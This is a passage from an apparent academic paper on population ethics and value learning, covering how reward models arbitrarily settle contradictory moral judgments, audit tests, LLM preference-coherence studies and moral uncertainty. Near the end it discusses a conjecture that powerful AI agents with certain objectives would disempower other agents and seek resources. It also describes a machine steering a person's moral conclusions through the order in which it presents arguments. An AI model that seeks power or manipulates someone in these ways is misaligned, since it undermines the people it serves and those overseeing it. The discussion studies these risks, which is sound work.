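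Brophy's paper is a philosophical argument, and he did not train a model this way to see whether it behaved better. The paper also leaves the problem of multiple equilibria largely unsolved. Brophy suggests comparing equilibria by scope, simplicity and fit with the evidence, as scientists compare theories. But in the example with six sentences, the total and average views have the same scope and simplicity by the model's measures, and the evidence in dispute is the four judgments themselves.

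Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, writes that language models "could potentially support" a computational version of wide reflective equilibrium, because they can compare principles, generate counterexamples and point out inconsistent judgments. His experiments test impartiality by comparing how people and language models judge classic moral dilemmas when the identities of those involved change. Neither he nor Brophy tested whether a model can help someone resolve a contradiction in her own judgments.

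Neuman also warns that a model may produce a polished reconciliation of views that still conflict, or offer safe abstractions that don't settle whose interests must give way. For the four worlds, a model could write that both the number of people and their quality of life matter. Few people would object to that summary, but it doesn't rank World 1 against World 4.

### How the order of arguments could steer the result

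In the formal model, the person compares all possible theories at every step, but someone talking to a machine encounters arguments one at a time and may revise her judgments after each.

The person who holds the four judgments and also prefers the 4 splendid lives to the 800 drab ones adopts the average view when she compares both views at the outset. If a machine instead explains the total view and asks her to adjust her commitments to it before mentioning any alternative, the result changes. With the weights of 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10, she gives up both the quality judgment and the judgment about the smaller groups, after which the total view fits her commitments perfectly.

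The machine then explains the average view fairly. That view contradicts five of her seven current commitments, so its account is only 0.490, compared with 1 for the total view, and she sees no reason to switch. Yet by the model's measure she has ended up in a worse state, with an achievement of 0.992 instead of the 0.998 she would have had with the average view. The machine told her nothing false and left nothing out, and it influenced the result only by choosing what to present first.

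This happens because she chooses between theories based on her current commitments, which the first argument has already changed. Faithfulness pulls her back towards her original judgments when she revises her commitments, but it doesn't affect her choice between theories because it is the same for each one. Freivogel cites two philosophers, Daniel Bonevac and Tristram McPherson, who had argued before the model was built that people can reach different equilibria depending on the order in which they make adjustments. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated a whole community and found it surprisingly hard to get its members to settle on a few shared equilibria, even though each member reached one individually.

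A real person might resist better than the model does. She may remember her original judgments, distrust the first argument she hears, or refuse to revise anything until she has heard the other side. But she may also be more vulnerable, because a machine also chooses the examples, the tone and when to stop.

A designer can remove the simplest version of the problem by having the machine present all the candidate views before it asks the person to revise anything, and save her original judgments so she can return to them. The machine could also take her through the arguments in a different order on another day and check whether she reaches the same judgments. But she can't hear every argument at once, and the machine still has to decide which ones are worth her time.

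## How a learner can settle the contradiction arbitrarily

A resolution is arbitrary when the choice of which judgment to give up depends on something that is no reason to think that judgment false. The plainest case is a coin toss. A less obvious one is the number of times a learner happened to ask each question. A machine also resolves the contradiction arbitrarily if it talks someone out of her quality judgment only because it explained the total view before the average view.

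A learner settles the contradiction arbitrarily when it gives up a judgment without responding to anything that bears on whether that judgment is true. A doctor who diagnosed patients by their bed numbers would be arbitrary in this sense, even when he happened to be right. A resolution can be uncertain or disputed without being arbitrary. If a learner gives up the quality judgment because people tend to underestimate large crowds, the evidence may be weak and the learner may be wrong, but the evidence is relevant to whether the judgment is true. Similarly, two doctors may read the same scan differently and each have reasons.

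One way to detect arbitrariness is to change only the suspected factor and see whether the verdict changes. If it does, the verdict is arbitrary, but a verdict that stays the same can be arbitrary too. For example, a program that always gave up whichever judgment came first alphabetically would drop addition every time it was retrained, even though alphabetical order is no reason to reject a judgment.

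### Four ways to keep three judgments

A maximal consistent subset of someone's judgments is a set of them that can all be true together but would become contradictory if she added any of her other judgments. Given transitivity, the person with the four judgments has exactly four such subsets, one for each judgment she could drop.

| Judgment dropped | Order of the worlds, best first | Views that fit |
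|---|---|---|
| Quality | 4, 3, 2, 1 | Total view |
| Addition | 1, 4, 3, 2 | Average view, or a critical-level view with a threshold of 5 |
| Equality | 2, 1, 4, 3 | Views that give very good lives absolute priority |
| Dominance | 3, 2, 1, 4 (or all tied) | Almost none |

Each subset puts a different world first, although some also allow ties. With a critical level of 5, World 1 scores 95 billion, because each of its billion people is 95 levels above the threshold. World 2 scores minus 700 billion, because its best-off people add 96 billion and the rest subtract 796 billion. Worlds 3 and 4 score minus 600 billion and minus 400 billion.

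Someone who gives very good lives absolute priority might first compare the total welfare of people at level 100 or above, and consider everyone else only to break ties. World 2 then comes first with 101 billion, World 1 second with 100 billion, and World 4 beats World 3 on the tie-break. Few people defend dropping dominance, apart from those who, like Knutsson, rank worlds by suffering alone.

Choosing a subset still doesn't choose an axiology. Adding a billion people at level 50 to World 1, for example, lowers the average from 100 to 75 but raises the critical-level score by 45 billion. The average and critical-level views also both imply what Arrhenius named the Sadistic Conclusion, that it can be better to add people whose lives are not worth living than to add people whose lives are (Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears, 2021, *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*).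 With a threshold of 5, adding a billion people at level 1 to World 1 lowers the critical-level score by 4 billion, but adding 100 million people at level −10 lowers it by only 1.5 billion.

A careless learner can also give up more judgments than it needs to. If the threshold is 2 instead of 5, the scores are 98, −100, 0 and 200 billion, so World 4 comes first, World 1 second and World 2 last. This ranking contradicts both the addition judgment and the quality judgment. At a threshold of 3, World 1 ranks first again. Someone who had to enter a threshold and liked small round numbers could easily choose 2 or 3.

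### Design decisions that choose for her

Few designers would knowingly choose a population axiology arbitrarily. They are more likely to do so through a decision that looks purely technical, such as how many questions to ask.

**Regularisation** is a penalty on large weights, which developers add to keep a model from fitting noise. Suppose a designer notices that the total and average views disagree about addition and quality and, to be safe, trains only on the equality and dominance judgments, which both views accept. As before, the learner scores worlds by a × total + b × average. In both judgments the preferred world has the higher total *and* the higher average, so the data can't show which of the two the person cares about. The penalty, which is proportional to a² + b², therefore determines how the learner divides weight between them.

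The smallest weights that produce a given gap in scores are proportional to how much each feature changes. If the total is measured in hundreds of billions, it rises by 1 between World 2 and World 3 and by 2 between World 3 and World 4, while the average rises by 0.5 and by 1. So a ends up twice as large as b, and the scores of the four worlds are proportional to 102, 7.5, 10 and 15. If a colleague stores the totals in billions instead, the total changes 200 times as much as the average, and a ends up 200 times as large as b. World 4 then scores 120,003 and World 1 only 20,100, even though people's answers are the same and only the unit has changed.

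**The starting point** can have a similar effect. Suppose the learner asks each of the four questions 100 times, so that the answers alone would give all four worlds equal scores. If the designer starts from existing scores and fits new ones by maximising the log-likelihood minus their squared distance from the old ones, the tie breaks in favour of the view used to set the old scores. Starting from total welfare (1, 3, 4 and 6, in hundreds of billions), the fitted model gives World 4 a 54% chance against World 1. Starting from average welfare divided by 20, it gives World 1 a 54% chance against World 4. A learner that picks the highest score acts on even these tiny leads. If the starting scores are random, the outcome depends on the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random draws.

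**The annotators' instructions** can build in an axiology even when they sound like neutral advice about how to be impartial. Suppose a designer tells people to imagine being a random inhabitant of each world. The prospects are then worth 100, 1.5, 2 and 3, which are the four worlds' averages. If the designer instead tells them to imagine being one of 200 billion possible people and to count never existing as zero, World 1 is worth 0.5 and the other values stay the same. These values are proportional to the worlds' totals.

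**The form of the question** matters too, because *Which is better?* forces a choice on someone who thinks two worlds are equally good or incomparable. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) examines a similar problem in language models that grade other models' replies. On a ten-point scale, the average gap between the scores of two replies was 0.19 for one grading model and 0.36 for the other, and neither model scored the first or second set of replies significantly higher overall. When the same models had to name a winner, their choice often changed from one trial to the next on many questions with almost no gap in scores. A learner that collected one forced answer per pair would record such an unstable choice as a preference. The order of the questions and the use of general rather than concrete wording can also arbitrarily affect which preference the learner records.

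**The error model**, the designer's assumption about how people go wrong, can also decide between World 1 and World 4, as can the choice between assuming exactly one mistake and assuming at least one. It is harder to tell whether these decisions are arbitrary. A designer who assumes that people undercount crowds, and has evidence for it, has taken a disputed position for a reason. If another designer makes the same assumption only because it came with the software, that designer has resolved the conflict arbitrarily. The two learners would be identical, so an auditor needs the designer's reasons as well as the program.

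### Tests for an auditor

An auditor could first retrain the learner with different seeds and vary how many times each question appears, while keeping the person's answer to each question the same. If the top-ranked world changes with the counts, then the counts determine the ranking. If it changes only with the seed, the data contain a tie that the learner should report. The effect of the counts follows mathematically from Bradley-Terry fitting, and Freivogel tracked how random tie-breaks changed the outcome in simulations of reflective equilibrium. Apparently nobody has retrained a working reward model on population judgments to look for either effect.

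The auditor could also remove one judgment at a time. A learner that fits the remaining three properly should rank the worlds as in the table above. Suppose the learner puts World 4 first when it has all four judgments. Removing the quality judgment will then leave the order unchanged, but removing the addition judgment should bring World 1 to the top. The auditor can thus identify the judgment the learner had already overridden, the one whose removal makes no difference, without looking inside the program. The auditor can then ask the designer why the learner overrode it. This test also seems to be untried on population judgments.

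A third test is to put the same material in a different order. Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) varied the order in 48,000 simulated conversations for *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*. In each conversation, a user asked one of four language models for advice on a moral dilemma and gave one consideration for an action and one against it. The two considerations came in either order, in a single message or in two successive ones. One of the four models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also rated the final advice in every conversation from −1 ("definitely do not do it") to 1 ("definitely do it").

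Reversing the order of the two considerations switched the advice between for and against in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. The models tended to side with whichever consideration the user mentioned last. This recency effect was significant only when the considerations came in separate messages, so that the models replied to one before seeing the other. Putting both considerations in one message instead of two switched the advice in 10% to 24% of cases. Irrelevant remarks about the weather had no effect.

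Tennant and colleagues used only one random seed per model, and the models' answers vary a little even at the most deterministic setting, so some of the switches may be random. But random switches would not favour the later consideration. If a learner used a model like these to interview someone about the four worlds, and the model summarised her view after each argument, the auditor should expect the last argument to count for too much. Tennant and colleagues point towards a simple remedy, which is to run the interview in several orders and treat any verdict that changes as unsettled.

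The fourth test compares retrained learners on cases that are not in the data. Two learners may both rank World 1 first but disagree about adding a billion people at level 50 to it, in which case the features determine the answer, not the person's judgments. An auditor can also check a single learner for consistency. If it prefers World 4 to some other population, it should still prefer World 4 when everyone there rises to level 4, 5 or 6.

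Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) ran a version of this check on language models in *Incoherent Values?* They took 100 statements about the world and wrote six variants of each, forming ladders of seven steps from least to most desirable. The models compared every step with the same 30 outside statements, 20 times each. A model with coherent preferences should never choose a higher step less often than a lower one against the same alternative. Averaged over 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the seven-step curves met this condition, ranging from 10.1% to 80.1%. When the models compared two steps of one ladder directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time. So they recognised which version was better but didn't apply that ranking consistently in comparisons with outside statements.

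The pass rate makes the models look somewhat worse than they are, because a single small dip anywhere in a curve counts as a failure. Most curves rose overall, and a smooth rising curve fitted them well. But a small dip can matter a lot for the four worlds, because the contradiction is one comparison that doesn't fit the other three.

### Coherence in language models

Language models matter to value learning because developers increasingly use their answers in place of human ones as training data, and because some researchers believe the models have acquired value systems of their own. The best-known case for that belief is *Utility Engineering*, in which Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models forced choices between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked each question in both orders, combined the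 answers, and fitted a utility to each outcome. Their statistical model resembles Bradley-Terry, except that each outcome's utility has its own mean and variance.

Larger models gave more decisive answers, and a single set of utilities predicted those answers better. Mazeika and colleagues also drew random triples of outcomes and estimated how often a model preferred the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. In the largest models, such cycles occurred in less than 1% of triples. The researchers conclude that coherent values emerge as models grow.

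That figure is compatible with many contradictions in particular areas. Five hundred outcomes form about 20.7 million triples, and 1% of those is about 207,000. Population theorists found their conflicts by constructing cases designed to expose them, not by sampling pairs of outcomes on topics such as parrots and property. Combining results from the two presentation orders also hides some instability, because a model that always chose the option listed first would appear perfectly indifferent.

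Ajayi and colleagues challenge this work. They draw on the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs's point that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is easy, and that the harder test is whether it predicts new ones. They also found that models did not steadily improve with size. In the GPT-5.4 family, the middle-sized model did better than both the smallest and the largest, with or without extended reasoning. Extended reasoning raised the pass rate at every size in that family, for example from 25% to 58% in the smallest model, but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5% to 70.7%.

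Two other 2026 papers question how much a fitted utility represents. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* tests whether one utility, measured in dollars, can account for a model's answers to different types of question, and points out that a transitive order does not establish that the amounts are coherent. A learner needs the amounts to weigh a gain in one place against a loss in another. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* fits utilities in much the same way as *Utility Engineering*, and all 28 fits predicted more than 85% of new choices. The models are then told that a sponsor will fund a particular outcome if their work wins a competition, and the paper reports a gap between the utilities and the models' behaviour.

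*Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) reports that language models contradicted themselves in up to 78% of comparisons, even within one school of moral thought. The study gave three fairly small open models four scenarios, phrased in three ways for each of three schools, and translated the answers into formal logic to look for conflicts. The 78% figure deserves little weight because it represents seven of nine pairs of answers to one scenario, about lying to a dying mother with dementia, under prompts that stress duty. Across all four scenarios, the rate for duty-based prompts was 25%, and it was lower for the other two schools.

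Some of these conflicts may not be contradictions. One prompt is about whether lying to the mother is right and another is about whether telling her the truth is right, and each includes a different argument. In one worked example, a person could sensibly give both answers. One answer mentions motives and consequences and the other mentions an obligation to weigh honesty against harm, so Nokhiz and colleagues conclude only that the two "do not completely align".

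None of these studies reports testing a model on a population paradox. Tennant and colleagues used everyday dilemmas and dilemmas for AI agents, and Nokhiz and colleagues used four scenarios, which concern a dying mother, a library, a hospital and an employee. Ajayi and colleagues left out statements that they could strengthen only in quantity, not in quality, which removed the trade-off at the centre of the four worlds. *Utility Engineering* comes nearest, because its outcomes vary in how many lives of a certain kind are at stake. A model's utility for those lives usually grew with the logarithm of their number, so going from one thousand to two thousand added as much utility as going from one billion to two billion. But nobody asked the models to weigh those numbers against how good the lives were.

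A perfect score on all these tests would not justify a ranking. All four orders in the table of subsets are transitive, as is the order produced by a learner that drops judgments alphabetically. The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to the language model GPT-4o implied a willingness to trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Hardly anyone would defend that exchange rate, even though a utility function can represent it.

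Coherence can even be a warning sign in a value learner. Ajayi and colleagues found the lowest pass rates for statements about religion and personal freedom, where people disagree deeply, and suggest that the models may be faithfully reproducing contradictions in their training data. A learner trained on one person's four judgments can likewise reproduce the contradiction among them. If it instead returns a consistent ranking, it has discarded one of her judgments, and the auditor should want to know which one and why.

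### Whether there is an answer to find

Someone might reply that every resolution is arbitrary because no judgment about populations is really true. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, and anti-realists deny this. Moberger quotes the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who considers the problems of population ethics a greater challenge to realism than the standard arguments against it. Moberger also quotes Shelly Kagan's suggestion that if morality is only a tool for our purposes, the best tool might be inconsistent.

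Moberger argues that the theorems support neither anti-realism nor a general distrust of moral intuition. He imagines a proof that 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4 are inconsistent. We take the reasons for both to be decisive, so we would have no idea what had gone wrong, and we might well lose faith in arithmetic. Nothing comparable happens when we find that avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion conflicts with other conditions. People already knew they might be wrong to reject the conclusion, and quite a few philosophers had accepted it.

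He adds that the conditions in the theorems are principles about every possible population, so one of them could be false but nearly true, like Newton's mechanics. A strange counterexample would then not affect our judgments about ordinary populations. This helps a learner less, because its data are four judgments about particular worlds, which also contradict each other. His comparison with free will applies more directly. Philosophers have long known that some plausible claims about freedom and responsibility can't all be true, but most don't conclude that there is no truth about the matter.

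Some anti-realist arguments are more specific. Christopher Cowie argues that the inconsistent conditions in one of Arrhenius's theorems are part of the concept of goodness. If so, the concept is incoherent, like that of a round square, and nothing can be good. Moberger answers that two of those conditions rule out the total and average views. He finds it far-fetched that anyone could refute these views just by understanding the word "good". Arrhenius has suggested that we could worry less about the inconsistency if moral judgments were attitudes rather than beliefs. Moberger replies that this would be a pleasant consequence of the theory but is no reason to believe it.

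If he is right, a learner can't infer from the contradiction alone that there is nothing to discover. What the learner should look for still depends on the metaethical view. A realist would have it look for evidence about which judgment is false: signs that a judgment comes from an unreliable process, or arguments for and against each of the four that don't depend on who is asking. The person's own settled opinion would be part of that evidence, but she could still be wrong after careful reflection.

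An anti-realist who thinks value depends on a person's own attitudes would have the learner find out which judgment the person is least committed to, and which one she would give up after seeing the whole circle. If she reaches the total view by one fair route and the average view by another, as reflective equilibrium allows, then on this view there is no further fact about her values to find, and any choice the learner makes between the two for her is arbitrary. Someone who regards moral judgments as attitudes that guide action could add that the conflict needs settling only when she has to choose. If Cowie is right that nothing is good, the learner can still record what she wants, as long as nobody mistakes the record for a discovery about what is good.

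These views differ on what would justify giving up a judgment, but the unit of measurement and the random seed are not justifications under any of them. An auditor can therefore run the tests without first settling whether moral realism is true.

### Whether practical choices depend on the answer

A more practical reply is that settling the contradiction arbitrarily may do little harm, because real decisions seldom resemble the choice between World 1 and World 4. Broome has warned that climate policy could depend on unsettled questions in population ethics. Arrhenius and colleagues answer that the leading axiologies may support the same policy, though for different reasons.

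Their most realistic example is a programme that invests in the education and status of young women in developing countries. The women and those around them live better lives, and some choose to have fewer children, which is a loss on the total view. But the programme also speeds up development and slows climate change, so later generations are better off and, on their assumptions, gain more people than are lost through the earlier fall in births. Both average and total wellbeing therefore rise. The table illustrates this with invented numbers, with 10 billion people alive this century without the programme and 9 billion with it.

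| | Total welfare | Average welfare | Score with a critical level of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No programme: 10 billion at 50, then 30 billion at 50 | 2,000 billion | 50 | 1,800 billion |
| Programme: 9 billion at 55, then 35 billion at 60 | 2,595 billion | 59 | 2,375 billion |
| Programme with fewer descendants: 9 billion at 55, then 25 billion at 60 | 1,995 billion | 58.7 | 1,825 billion |

In the second row, every view favours the programme. A view that gives priority to lives at level 100 also favours it, because nobody reaches that level and the view falls back on the total. A learner that had worked out what each of these views recommends could act without deciding which judgment to drop. In the third row, families stay smaller for generations, which outweighs the lives that a milder climate makes possible. The total view then narrowly opposes the programme, while the average and critical-level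 views still support it. The agreement therefore depends on a demographic forecast, and a learner would have to check for each decision whether the views agree.

Arrhenius and colleagues acknowledge several limits. There may be no policy that is best on every view. Views that agree on the best option can still disagree widely about how much worse 95% of a target is than 100%, which a politician who has to bargain across issues needs to know. Animals are a further exception, because changes in their environment tend to affect how many of them live more than how well each one lives, and the total and average views can disagree about changes in number.

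They also reply that the theorems assume populations of unlimited size, whereas any real policy concerns a limited range. The upper limit can be enormous, such as 10⁵⁸, one estimate of how many simulated human lives the available energy in the universe could support. A ranking can follow the total view exactly within that range and count extra people for less and less beyond it. Such a ranking satisfies versions of the usual conditions restricted to that range, and it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion in its general form.

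This doesn't help the person with the four judgments. If we multiply all four populations by a thousand, Worlds 1 and 4 have one trillion and 200 trillion people, well inside the range, where the ranking puts World 4 first. That contradicts her quality judgment, just as the ordinary total view does. Arrhenius and colleagues raise the same worry. If a very good life is 100 times as good as a drab one, their bounded ranking can still place drab lives above a splendid population of up to 10⁵⁶ people. They also grant that people who lean towards the average view couldn't accept the ranking.

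Agreement between axiologies is more useful to a learner that picks one policy from a short list than to one that, like a reward model, scores every outcome and then trades those scores against cost, risk and other goals. Even when all the views favour the education programme, the second learner has to decide how much of a health budget to give up for it, and the value of the gain differs greatly between views.

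## Rankings that leave the contradiction unsettled

Any learner with one complete ranking of worlds has to contradict at least one of the person's four judgments. Eckersley concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives shouldn't have such a ranking. Philosophers are unsure which judgment to give up, and there is no political agreement either, so he thinks it would be irresponsible to build an answer into a machine. He instead proposes an uncertain objective, where the learner can either leave some pairs of worlds unranked or assign probabilities to several complete rankings.

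### Leaving comparisons undecided

A ranking that leaves some pairs of options unranked is a partial order. Eckersley notes that some systems already let people answer that they don't know which option is better, or that they don't mind. He thinks these systems treat some people as unsure or indifferent when they may be *torn* between aims that they can't trade off against each other. A partial order can record this conflict by leaving the options unranked.

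The learner cannot leave just one comparison undecided. Suppose it accepts addition, equality and dominance, and tries to leave only the quality judgment undecided. World 4 is then better than World 3, which is at least as good as World 2, which is at least as good as World 1. By transitivity, World 4 is better than World 1, so the comparison is decided, contrary to her quality judgment. The same thing happens whichever judgment the learner tries to leave open, because the other three form a chain between the two worlds in question. So at least two comparisons in any cycle of this kind must stay undecided, which is Eckersley's first theorem.

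For the four worlds, two are enough. If the learner keeps the dominance judgment, it has three options.

| Judgments left undecided | What the learner still ranks | Worlds that no other world beats |
|---|---|---|
| Addition and equality | 1 ≥ 4 > 3, with World 2 incomparable to the rest | 1 and 2 (and 4, if it ties with 1) |
| Addition and quality | 4 > 3 ≥ 2, with World 1 incomparable to the rest | 1 and 4 |
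| Equality and quality | 2 ≥ 1 and 4 > 3, with no ranking across the pairs | 2 and 4 (and 1, if it ties with 2) |

A complete ranking can agree with three of her judgments and contradict the fourth. These partial orders agree with two, and whether they contradict the other two depends on what a gap means. A gap contradicts nothing if it means that the learner doesn't know which world is better, but it does contradict her if it means that neither world is at least as good as the other, because she judged that one of them was.

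### Acting when the ranking is silent

Eckersley lists several things a system could do with an undecided comparison and considers none of them ideal.

It could **wait**, which is sensible if delay does little harm and new evidence is coming. But if the world is already heading towards World 4, waiting amounts to choosing it.

The learner could ask a person. If it asks the person whose contradictory judgments left the gap in the ranking, she will be as torn as before, but she can still decide this case and take responsibility for her decision. The learner shouldn't then treat that decision as evidence that she has resolved the general question.

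It could **choose at random** among the worlds that no other world beats. This excludes World 3, which some of the earlier lotteries allowed, but it still leaves the future of billions of people to chance.

It could **treat undecided worlds as equally good**, but this leads back to a contradiction. In the last row of the table, World 1 is incomparable with both World 3 and World 4. If World 1 were as good as each of them, Worlds 3 and 4 would be equally good, yet everyone is better off in World 4 than in World 3.

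Finally, it could **avoid the choice** by looking for an option that is clearly better, such as the education programme that raised both total and average welfare. This is the best response when such an option exists.

A system that may always switch to an incomparable option can also end up, over a series of decisions, with an option worse than the one it started with. In Parfit's example, being a writer would not be better for you than being a doctor, and being a doctor would not be better than being a slightly less successful writer. The system could therefore switch from writer to doctor and then to less successful writer, which is worse than the original option. This can happen because "not better than" is not transitive.

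All three partial orders allow this. If addition and equality are undecided, the learner may go from World 4 to World 2 and then to World 3. If either of the other pairs is undecided, it may go from World 4 to World 1 and then to World 3. In each case it ends with 200 billion people at level 2 who could have been at level 3, although neither move was to a worse world.

The learner may also move directly between Worlds 1 and 4, in either direction, if it leaves the quality judgment undecided. If it keeps the quality judgment but leaves addition and equality undecided, it may still go from World 1 to World 2 and then to World 4. So it can rank World 1 at least as high as World 4, perhaps much higher, and still bring about World 4 through individually permissible choices.

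A designer could prevent the worst of this by forbidding the learner to choose anything worse than an option it has already passed up. After leaving World 4 for World 1, it would refuse World 3. But the learner would then need a record of every option it ever had, and two learners facing the same choice would act differently because of their histories. Eckersley similarly thinks that systems that learn from scattered pairwise comparisons may need to keep records and even "regret" past actions.

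### A vague neutral level

Broome (2005) gives a reason why some comparisons between populations might have no clear answer. Most of us think that adding a person to the world is often neither good nor bad in itself. As Broome describes this view, we care about making people's lives go well, but how good a new person's own life would be is not a reason for or against creating her.

This seems to hold for a range of welfare levels. But it can't mean that adding someone anywhere in the range leaves the world *exactly* as good as before. If it did, adding a person at level 2 and adding her at level 8 would be equally good, even though she is clearly better off at level 8. Broome therefore considers two other accounts. On one, adding someone in the range makes the world neither better nor worse nor equally good. On the other, which he defends, there is a single neutral level, but its location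 is vague. *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* compares this kind of vagueness to colour. Pure red is definitely redder than a reddish orange, and bluish purple definitely isn't, but some colours in between are borderline.

The neutral level works like the threshold in a critical-level view, so the four worlds can illustrate the effect of a vague neutral level. If the level is c, their scores in billions are 100 − c, 300 − 200c, 400 − 200c and 600 − 200c. Suppose c could be anywhere from 0 to 10.

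| Judgment | True when the neutral level is |
|---|---|
| Addition | At most about 1.01 |
| Equality | Anywhere in the range |
| Dominance | Anywhere in the range |
| Quality | At least about 2.51 |

Equality and dominance are definitely true, and addition and quality are borderline. This is one of the three partial orders from before, with exactly the two gaps that Eckersley's theorem requires. Vagueness adds some information. Addition and quality are never true at the same level, so the learner can be sure that at least one of them is false but can't tell which.

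Bykvist (2007) explains why Broome would want the level to be vague. A high level makes the Sadistic Conclusion harder to accept, and a low one does the same for the Repugnant Conclusion.

The main objection is that this approach leaves too many comparisons undecided, which Broome calls greediness. Suppose that everyone in World 1 falls from level 100 to level 10, and that 200 billion people are added at level 5, in the middle of the neutral range. The original people lose 90 billion units in total. The newcomers add 200 × (5 − c) billion, so the change is an improvement if c is below 4.55 and a loss if it is higher. The neutral range includes values on both sides of 4.55, so the learner cannot tell whether the change is better or worse. The supposedly neutral addition has prevented it from ranking the change as worse, despite the disaster for the original people.

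Thornley (2023), in *Papers in Population Ethics*, proves a more extreme version for critical-range views, on which one population is at least as good as another only if it scores at least as high at every level in the range. For any population of wonderful lives and any population of awful ones, either adding enough slightly good lives to the wonderful population makes it no longer better than the awful one, or adding enough slightly bad lives to the awful population makes it no longer worse than the wonderful one. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the intuition of neutrality*, argues that greediness is acceptable. It may be acceptable in a theory of value, but it is a serious drawback for a learner, because the verdicts it removes are mostly about choices that change how many people live, and the learner needs a population axiology for exactly those choices.

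### Imprecision between quality and quantity

Parfit looked for the gaps elsewhere, in comparisons where different values conflict. In his example, Bach and Einstein were both great geniuses, but they were not *precisely* equally great, and knowing all the facts would not change this. He thought worlds could likewise be "imprecisely equally good" when one has better lives and the other has more welfare. This relation is not transitive either.

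In *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, Arrhenius explains how Parfit used imprecision against an argument that reaches the Repugnant Conclusion in many rounds. Each round adds people who are slightly worse off, benefits the people already there, and then evens out everyone's welfare. Parfit could accept that the additions are improvements, but he held that each evened-out world is only imprecisely as good as the one before. The argument then fails at many steps, and the splendid world at the start can still be better than the drab one at the end.

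The four worlds have only one evening-out step, from World 2 to World 3, and a single gap in the ranking doesn't remove the contradiction. If Parfit kept addition, dominance and quality, he would have to conclude that World 2 is *better* than World 3, not imprecisely equal to it. He would then have to reject the equality judgment outright, and could defend this by saying that a billion people lose the best things in life when they fall from 101 to 2.

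Arrhenius doubts that imprecision helps even in the longer argument. In Parfit's version, the best-off fall only from 101 to 99 in the first round while the others rise from 95 to 99. The people who gain may get more of the best things in life, so quality and quantity can both improve, in which case no values conflict.

His other objection is more damaging. A life can include all the best things and still be barely worth living if it also contains enough suffering, as when sixty splendid years are followed by twenty horrible ones. A large population of people with such lives has not lost the best things in life, so a conflict between quality and quantity can't explain why it is no better than a splendid population. But if it is better than the splendid population, then by the principle behind the dominance judgment, so is a drab population of the same size in which everyone is slightly better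 off than these people. Parfit mentioned such lives but set aside the questions they raise.

Arrhenius also thinks that an imprecise comparison should become clear once enough people gain. If one person's slight loss is only imprecisely as bad as another person's equal gain is good, a thousand or a million such gains should make the comparison clear. A learner that relied on imprecision would have to know how many gains are enough, which the four judgments don't provide. They also don't provide what each life contains, which the learner would need to know because two lives at level 3 could differ completely in their best moments.

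### Probabilities over complete rankings

In his other proposal, Eckersley assumes, at least for the calculation, that one complete ranking is correct, and he gives each candidate ranking a probability of being correct. At least one of the four judgments is false whichever ranking is correct, so their probabilities of being false add up to at least 100%, and the highest must be at least 25%. His second theorem is that for a cycle of n judgments, the highest is at least 1/n.

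The limit is higher if the learner is certain of some judgments. A learner that is certain of dominance has to spread the 100% over the other three judgments, so at least one of them has at least a 33% chance of being false.

Suppose the learner gives a probability of 45% to the total view, 35% to the average view, and 20% to a view that gives very good lives absolute priority. The total view orders the populations 4, 3, 2, 1; the average view orders them 1, 4, 3, 2; and the priority view orders them 2, 1, 4, 3.

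| Judgment | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|
| Addition | 65% |
| Equality | 80% |
| Dominance | 100% |
| Quality | 55% |

The learner can now report that each of her judgments is more likely true than false, without implying that all four are true. This describes her position better than any single ranking does.

The learner still has to choose a world. World 4 is the most likely to be best, at 45%, followed by World 1 at 35% and World 2 at 20%. But World 1 has a 55% chance of being better than World 4. So the learner would pick World 4 if it chose the world most likely to be best, and World 1 if it compared the two leading candidates directly. Eckersley suggests choosing the option most likely to be best only if it leads by some margin, and otherwise asking for supervision. World 4 leads by 10 points, so the learner would bring it about if the required margin were 5 points and ask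 for supervision if it were 15. Somebody has to set that margin, because the person's judgments don't determine it.

A system that compares each pair separately, like the preference models that allow cycles, could give all four judgments a probability of 95%. Eckersley points out that these numbers could not be probabilities over a single ranking.

He makes two further conjectures about powerful systems. The *totalitarian convergence conjecture* is that powerful agents whose objectives are certain and open-ended will try to disempower other agents in all or almost all cases, because the others might get in the way. The *pluralistic non-convergence conjecture* is that powerful agents with uncertain objectives won't do this unless the others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. He supports both by analogy with totalitarian politics, which has often rested on moral certainty. He also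 conjectures that there are more impossibility theorems about wellbeing than about freedom or knowledge only because people have studied wellbeing mathematically for longer.

The conjecture about uncertain agents is doubtful. A learner unsure whether to maximise total or average welfare has reason to want resources and influence under either view. Its uncertainty would restrain it only where the views disagree about how to use them.

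### How a small credence can decide

The probabilities alone don't measure how much is at stake on each view. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology*, take the stakes into account by treating moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. For each option, they multiply its value under each axiology by their credence in that axiology (how probable they consider it), then add up the results to get the option's expected value. The best option is the one with the highest expected value.

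They prefer this to following the axiology one finds most credible. Under that rule, someone with only 10% credence in her favourite theory might choose an option that she is 90% sure is much worse than another.

The learner has to put the axiologies on a common scale before adding up their values. Greaves and Ord illustrate the difficulty with a choice between 4 people at level 50 and 16 people at level 25. If the learner gives the total and average views a credence of one half each, the larger population seems to come out ahead, because it has 200 more units of total welfare and only 25 fewer of average welfare. But multiplying all the average view's numbers by a million would put the smaller population ahead without changing how the average view ranks populations.

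One solution is to match the scales using a change that is good on both views, which is raising the welfare of a fixed group. We can use the billion people of World 1. Raising each of them by one level adds 1 to the average and 1 billion to the total, so one level of average welfare counts as much as 1 billion units of total welfare. The table uses this scale for a learner with 1% credence in the total view and 99% in the average view. For example, the expected value of World 1 is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 100, or 100.

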